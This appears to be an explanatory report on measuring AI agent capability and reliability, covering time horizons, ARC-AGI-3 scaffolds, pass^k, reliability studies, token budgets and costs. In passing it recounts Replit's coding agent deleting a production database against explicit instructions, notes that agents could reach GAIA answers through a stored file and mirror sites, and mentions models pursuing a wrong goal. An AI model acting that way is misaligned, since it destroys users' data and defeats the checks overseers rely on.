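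When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, the same as METR's own figure. This agreement is partly circular, because the exchange rate came from comparing the index with METR's horizons. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, provides a better test. It scores 19 points above GPT-5, or 3.8 doublings, which would raise GPT-5's horizon from 3.6 hours to about 50. METR's November update put the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week, which is surprisingly close given that METR had changed its tasks in between.

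The conversion is much rougher for individual models. Aigazine reports that the index predicts METR's horizons with an R² of 0.92, but also that it predicted 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. METR measured about 5 and 6 hours. Gains on the two scales correlate strongly, but a high R² is easy to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, and the index itself includes software engineering tests.

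The conversion from index scores to time horizons also depends on which tests the index includes. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converted the scores of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's in-house version of the index. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reduced the number of tests from 25 to 11. This shifted all the values slightly, so *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* worked out the conversion again.

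### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, has made both static and interactive ones. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model looks at examples of a visual puzzle and gives an answer. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays simple two-dimensional games and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline, so full marks require efficiency as well as success. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

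At launch in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The table compares later models on all three tests. Most figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard-setup scores of the two November models come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
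|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

(The results page doesn't name the setup for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. It is presumably the adapted one, given the 79% on the other.)

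From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, scores on the static tests rose by 1.0 and 3.3 points, while the score on the interactive test, ARC-AGI-3, rose by 62.5 points on the same setup. But the static tests had almost no room left for improvement. Ten models released between June and November scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and none scored higher. ARC-AGI-2 scores had already risen from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from under 1% to 79% in eight months, so they may have risen somewhat faster at the same stage, but two tests are too few to establish a pattern. Agentic scores don't always rise this much. Willison notes that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on ExploitGym, a security test, rose only from 30.3% to 42.4%.

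### How the scaffold changed the score

The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ only in the scaffold. OpenAI noticed that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

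OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the effect. On the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. On the adapted setup, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The lowest of these scores came with reasoning effort set to "none", and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it is still 34 points above the model's best on the standard setup.

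The results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, but the second score used an adapted scaffold, so the model doesn't account for the whole difference. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge gain. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare models, and it is fair for tracking models over time. The adapted score is more relevant to what agents can do, since someone with a job to get done would use the better scaffold.

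The jump seems to have come from models getting better at discovering and remembering a game's rules, rather than from small gains in step accuracy compounding over many moves. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. Instead, it found that performance was closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

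Some of the gain may also be specific to this kind of game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness, a private test of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made the test, thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

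An agentic test scored as a percentage has the same upper limit as any other test scored that way. On the adapted setup, ARC-AGI-3 scores came close to that limit within six months of the test's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, alongside 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of maths problems with checkable answers. In February 2026 OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified, an agentic coding test in which agents fix real software bugs, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

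### Where longer tasks are harder

In July 2025, METR put agentic and single-turn benchmarks on the same scale by estimating time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. Science questions, maths contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks all gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks, which are agentic, were in the middle of this group. Their horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with about every three months on a mock maths contest, where the model only answers questions.

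On this evidence, agents' time horizons were not growing faster than those of models answering single questions. The estimates are rough, because for some benchmarks METR had only an overall score and assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks. Still, they suggest that scores flatten while horizons grow exponentially mostly because the two are measured on different scales.

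Other domains had very different horizons or growth rates. Agents that operate websites and desktop programs had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than the main group's, which put them about two years behind, but their horizons grew at a similar pace. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. METR warns that people may publish benchmarks mainly in areas where progress is about to come, so the exponential trends may partly reflect selection.

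Time horizons are a useful measure only if longer tasks are harder. Length strongly predicts difficulty on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, but hardly matters for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this trend, its 50% horizon, the video length at which it would answer half the questions correctly, is over 1,000 minutes, but we can infer very little about its abilities from that figure.

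METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps. The question stays about as long and still depends on a few moments. When METR counted only the relevant parts of each video, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point per doubling of length, and the true change could be zero. This fits the simple model of errors well, since extra length should matter only if it adds chances to fail. On a test of freelance programming jobs, the fee for a job also didn't predict whether o1 could do it.

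On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the link between how long a question takes people and how well models answer it weakened as scores neared the maximum. The best models did about as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, which left no slope from which to calculate a time horizon.

### Whether "exponential" depends on the axis

Lewis's objection that capability has no unit of fixed size applies to both scales. The size of an ECI unit depends on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves fit the benchmark data about equally well. METR's hours have a fixed size, but the time people need seems to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables takes somewhat longer over them than an adult does, while a graduate mathematics exam might take that adult weeks longer than it takes a doctoral student. If human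 times do rise this way, steady improvement in AI ability would look exponential when measured in hours, even though the exponential came from the human times.

Lewis then shows that treating hours as capability leads to a conclusion few people would accept. METR's horizons were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute increase is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so one version update would count as more progress than the entire history of AI up to Claude Opus 4.5.

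The same argument casts some doubt on the 2024 speed-up, which appears both on METR's chart and in the ECI. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. METR's trend bends at a score of about 25%, roughly where its suite moves from single actions to many-step tasks. The two measures may therefore share a distortion, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm the speed-up. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would produce the same pattern.

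The best answer starts from a point Lewis accepts, that the two charts differ only in their axis. A commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that a straight line on a scale like the ECI is already exponential improvement, because each unit multiplies the odds of success. Changing the axis doesn't change the order of the models or the date when a trend reaches a given task. If agents will manage 200-hour tasks in July 2027, they will reach the matching ECI score in the same month. A complete halt would also look flat on every axis. The axis affects only whether growth counts as speeding up, steady or slowing down, and the unit for judging that has to suit the purpose. Hours are a sensible unit for someone delegating work.

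Lewis accepts finishing tasks twice as long as a reasonable proxy for being twice as productive, but thinks the link to economic value is loose and prefers money as the least bad measure. Money has a clear meaning, but extrapolating it is no safer than extrapolating task length. Another commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. Measuring capability in hours also has a limit, as noted on the writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter. Once agents can do tasks that no human can do, the horizon has to become infinite, even if the agents have improved only slightly.

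## Repeated trials of the same task

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Suppose two agents both average 60%. Agent A always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while agent B solves each task 60% of the time. Over eight attempts at each task, agent A succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks, and agent B on fewer than 2%.

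### pass^k

The measure that separates the two agents is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, then

pass^k = the mean of p^k over all tasks

For agent A, p is always 1 or 0, so raising it to a power doesn't change it. For agent B, pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. A more common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It reverses the ranking, because over eight attempts agent B solves 99.9% of the tasks at least once and agent A still solves 60%.

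Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k along with a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a policy document, and changes the records of a shop or an airline. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o had an average success rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, and with perfectly consistent results it would have been 61%. GPT-4o was therefore somewhere between agent A and agent B. (The simulated customer's wording also changed between attempts, so some of the inconsistency is a reaction to that.)

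τ²-bench, a successor, lets the customer use tools too and adds 114 tasks in telecom support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists an average of 87.9% for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, ranging from 81.5% on airline tasks to 97.8% on telecom. On the newer τ³-bench, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the highest of the four scores on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* in June 2026, at 72.9%. These are averages over single attempts, and an average of 87.9% could mean a pass^4 anywhere from 60% to 88%.

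The *Dev Set Leaderboard* for CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, gives both measures. The last column below shows what each model's pass^3 would be if the model were equally likely to succeed on every task.

| Model | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 31% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 37% | 10% |

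GPT-5.2 has the highest average of the four models, but Claude Opus 4.6 is more likely to succeed three times in a row on the same task. All four are much more consistent than they would be if they had the same chance of success on every task, so most of the variation comes from differences between tasks.

### What this means for retrying

The same mixture appears in longer tasks. Over six runs of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task on each run, only about 3% of the tasks would have given the same result all six times.

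The next table compares coin tosses with METR's breakdown, assuming that GPT-5 solves the "sometimes" tasks half the time.

| Attempts | At least one success, coin tosses | At least one success, METR's thirds | All succeed, coin tosses | All succeed, METR's thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% | 6% | 35% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 67% | 0.4% | 33% |

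Retrying soon stops helping, because the agent fails the tasks in the "never" group however many times it tries. On these assumptions, an agent that has failed once has a 17% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, and one that has failed three times has less than a 6% chance. Even the early gains are useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

Models that treat failure as chance, such as Ord's half-life, are inaccurate for repeated trials of one task but can be about right for a chain of unrelated tasks. If a project consists of two different tasks picked at random from this group, the chance of finishing both is 25% whether each task is a coin toss or the tasks fall into METR's thirds. The half-life model underestimates the chance that an agent repeating one task will succeed every time, and overestimates the chance that a retry will succeed after a failure.

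Someone who needs the same report every week can find out in a few trials whether the agent can produce it, so they are in a better position than a 50% success rate suggests. But "always" in METR's data means six successes in six attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would achieve that 53% of the time.

### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reliability improves as fast as accuracy. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, it divides reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether the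 agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules and how little harm it does when it does break them.

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each request, made its tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of its data, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

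Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability (which leaves out safety) improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The dimensions improved at different rates:

- Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order.
- Robustness to tool failures and format changes was already close to its maximum for most models. Rewording the request still hurt many of them.
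- Within predictability, calibration improved noticeably, which means that average confidence came closer to the average success rate. Agents' ability to tell which particular tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models got worse.
- Recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Accuracy rose more than reliability partly because some reliability scores had less room to rise. A robustness score that starts at 0.90 can't gain 40 points, as accuracy did. The next table averages scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* separately for the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents. The last column shows the difference between the two groups as a share of the less accurate group's distance from a perfect score.

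| Measure | Least accurate five | Most accurate five | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | two-thirds |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | a fifth |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | over half |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | about half |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.98 | over four-fifths |

Measured this way, only consistency clearly lags behind accuracy. Predictability and robustness lag slightly, and safety is ahead.

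Even that result needs some care, because an agent that always fails counts as consistent. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent, which solved 17% of the tasks, has a consistency score of 0.80. An agent can therefore become less consistent as it starts to solve tasks it used to fail.

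Accuracy and outcome consistency together give a more useful number, the chance that an agent will repeat a success. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, which implies that when GPT-5.5 gets a customer's request right once, it does so again about 93% of the time. On GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports an accuracy of 62.8%, the chance of repeating a success is about 80%.

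The final version also corrects a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency. In the February preprint, a task got zero unless all five runs agreed, so one solved in four of five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file stored with the task and on websites that hosted copies, and they blocked these routes.

Some widely quoted figures predate these changes. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one-seventh as fast on τ-bench. The final version finds more progress on τ-bench than on GAIA, so those ratios are out of date. The broader finding that reliability lags behind accuracy held up with the new models. All of them were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were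 no more reliable on GAIA.

The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. It included only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score. It did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of errors remain as models improve. They split a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and a random part (variance):

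error = bias² + variance

If an agent passes a pass-or-fail task with probability p, its error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). Agent A's 40% error is all bias, because it fails the same tasks every time. Agent B's 40% error consists of 16 points of squared bias and 24 points of variance, so variance makes up 60% of its error. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. They use this formula for coding tasks and a related one for multiple-choice questions.

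For most questions, the study collected at least 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, questions about AI safety, and software bugs from SWE-bench. In every setting, the random share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had a substantially higher random share on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

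This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes random errors, since a model may reason for longer because it is already failing at the task. In the same study, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share of error for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which supports that explanation.

On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as random, though the results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, they got closer to the target, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

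The random share of an agent's error can rise even as the agent becomes more reliable. If agent B's success rate improves from 60% to 90% on every task, its total error falls from 40 points to 10. Variance falls from 24 points to 9, but squared bias falls proportionally more, from 16 points to 1, so the random share rises from 60% to 90%.

Random errors are also easier to remove than bias. When o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, averaging the answers in groups of up to 32 reduced the variance in inverse proportion to group size and left the bias unchanged. An agent can't average its actions this way if it can't undo them.

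The main weakness is Hägele and colleagues' conclusion about AI risk. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks mostly have clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully wrong, so the models had little opportunity to show a consistently bad goal. They acknowledge that where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. A model could also pursue a bad goal by different means each time, with mixed success, which would count as variance.

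### Which uses need consistency

On any given task, agents become more reliable as models improve. METR's 80% and 50% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the success rate on a task that agents used to finish half the time eventually rises to 80%. But agents still succeed only some of the time on the hardest tasks they can do. Reliability is rising with capability but not catching up, and the Princeton results suggest that consistency in particular is improving more slowly than capability.

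Inconsistency between trials matters little when one success is enough and results are easy to check, as with a proof that a computer can verify. It also matters less when a person reviews the work, which is why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. An agent that gave the same ideas every time would be worse for brainstorming.

Consistency matters most when an agent acts without review and its actions are hard to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Replit's coding agent deleted an entire production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. An agent that could flag its own likely failures would be safer, because it could pass those cases to a person. GPT-5.5 can do this only partly. In pairs of τ-bench tasks where it solved one and failed the other, it was more confident about the solved one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for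 guessing.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that unattended agents in high-stakes work need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day still gets about ten wrong. They expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If each tenfold reduction in errors per step is also about equally hard, and takes about the same time, the length of tasks agents can complete will grow exponentially. Agents could then take on much longer tasks every year and still be years away from handling refunds unattended.

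## Experiments that add compute, checking or more agents

The same model can often finish harder tasks when it can use more tokens, when something checks its work, or when several copies share the job. But each further gain from extra tokens tends to take more tokens than the last, checking works best on tasks that split into small steps, and teams of agents often do worse than one agent with the same budget.

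### Larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how agents' success changes with the number of tokens they may use. The main results are in AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), and the experimental details are in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

AISI tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarised long histories. AISI also used earlier data from two sets of hacking tasks. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a task normally counted as solved if any answer was right. The table compares AISI's token limit with the highest limit that evaluators typically use.

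| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

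The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. Between 1 million and 10 million tokens, performance on them rose by about 25%. HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau, since a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. (The FrontierMath figure is rough, because AISI used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.)

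Older models tended to level off sooner. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at much smaller budgets than most later models. The later models also solved more tasks on every benchmark and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. It was less clear that they were better at saving tokens. However, on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

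An agent's progress can level off because it is stuck or because it has little of the task left to do. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued because it seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the steps.

In 2024, human experts gained more than agents from extra hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Agents can now use much larger budgets before their performance levels off. But AISI's experiments didn't compare agents with humans, so they don't show whether agents now gain as much from extra time as people do.

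### Time horizons depend on the budget

A token limit affects long tasks most, because an agent may run out of tokens before it finishes. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens used in a successful run increased with the time the task would take a person. In round numbers, a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

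AISI describes this relationship as proportional, but tokens seem to grow faster than human time in its round numbers. Between a one-minute task and a one-hour task, human time grows 60-fold, while tokens grow about a thousandfold, from thousands to millions. AISI also reports a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which matches the round numbers better if it describes how human time grows with tokens. In that case, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 10 to 27 times as many tokens.

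A larger token budget also lengthens the measured horizon. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI later raised the limit to 50 million, the longest horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

Twenty times as many tokens therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long. If the same rate held over a wider range, a tenfold increase in the horizon would take 35 to 50 times as many tokens, which is a good reason to be careful about saying that the gains compound. Success rates on the hacking tasks also rise with the logarithm of the token budget, as AISI had reported earlier, so an agent improves steadily only if its budget grows exponentially.

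The higher limit also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That increase would shorten the earlier doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods. The old limit had held back the newer models most. So some of the growth in what agents can do appears only if users let them use more tokens on each task.

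### What long runs cost

METR usually lets agents continue until more tokens have stopped helping, so a low token limit is less of a problem for its chart. But the longest horizons might be too expensive to be useful. To find out whether they are, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), divided the cost of reaching a model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. This gives an hourly cost to compare with a human engineer's pay.

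METR had published a chart of horizon against cost for several models. Ord found that each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest, and that beyond it, cost grows faster than the horizon. At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the models' limits, they rose to about $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3.

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes, or roughly $10 in total, and $120 an hour at a horizon of two hours, or roughly $240 in total. The total cost was therefore about 25 times as high for a horizon 2.7 times as long. Ord defines a model as saturated when a 10% increase in cost lengthens its horizon by only 1%.

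Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this "moderate evidence" that even hourly costs are rising exponentially, and inferred that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's chart. But his sample was small, and the costs of o3 and GPT-5, which matter most to the trend, were estimates based on the price of the older o1.

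Another problem is that the chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, rather than what it typically spends. To reach a two-hour horizon, an agent has to solve some tasks much longer than two hours, and the limit must be high enough for those. Dividing that limit by two hours therefore makes a typical two-hour task look more expensive than it is. In METR's run-by-run data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29.

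In the same data, the cost of successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon has not risen relative to the human cost, and the median is around 3% for recent models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, and someone who uses an agent pays for both. But if half the runs fail and failures cost as much as successes, each success costs only about 6% of the human cost, before the cost of checking which runs succeeded.

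These figures are better evidence than Ord's about the typical cost of using an agent. His analysis is still useful for the last part of each model's range, where a slightly longer horizon can take a lot more compute. Higher spending on the same work is also different from higher spending on more work. A person who charges eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job has not become less efficient. Task length may not fully capture the amount of work, since METR found in November that models did worse on costlier tasks of the same length.

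### Compute beyond the training range

Whether more tokens keep letting a model complete longer tasks may depend on how it was trained. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes a hypothetical model trained on tasks where it writes at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. In one kind of scaling, extra tokens improve the model's results only up to about that limit. In the other, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation", results keep improving at a million tokens or more.

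A few unusually long training tasks shouldn't change the answer, so Tillman sets the limit, N, at the level of compute per task below which 99% of the training compute falls. He then describes the gains beyond N by their ceiling and slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which results stop improving. The slope compares the actual gains with those expected from the curve f, fitted to results below N:

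performance at compute C = f(N) + slope × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of tasks at N, and the curve predicts 60% at ten times N. If it reaches 55%, its slope is 0.5. A model with a slope of zero gains nothing beyond its training range.

Tillman believes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, were in this last position. He thinks companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily detect partial progress.

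The distinction is a good one, but outsiders can seldom test it because companies don't publish how much compute they use per training task. AISI's results fit Tillman's account, since newer models kept improving at budgets where some older ones had levelled off. But the results would look the same if companies had trained the newer models on longer tasks. In that case, getting models to keep improving at even larger budgets would require longer and more expensive training runs, whereas with compute extrapolation a user could get further improvement by raising the token limit.

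The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* covers a longer period, but its results are similarly ambiguous. It found that performance eventually levelled off with more tokens in every release period. The largest useful token budget grew over time, while the gain per token showed no consistent trend. It also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute per task to compensate, so using more compute per task is a rather inefficient substitute for a better model.

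### Checking answers

AISI's experiments also tested the effect of telling an agent whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one submission raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because the agents could already check their work or soon began to repeat the same answer.

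The gains without feedback overstate how well the agents would do in practice, because AISI counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and a user would have to know which one to take. When AISI counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. This is the same problem as in the earlier model of self-correction.

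### A million moves without an error

Checking can also happen at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves did well up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed almost every time with more.

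Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, uses a fresh model call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the context stays short and self-conditioning can't build up.

Several calls vote on each move. MAKER keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other, and then passes that answer on to the next step. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is

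P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap the right and wrong votes, the wrong answer wins instead. The swapped sequence has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. Without voting, the same model would have a 50% chance of making 693 moves without an error.

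The required lead grows very slowly with task length. The next table uses the formula to show the lead needed for a 95% chance of finishing without any error.

| Chance that a vote is wrong | Lead needed for a million steps | Lead needed for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 4 |
| 1% | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 8 | 11 |

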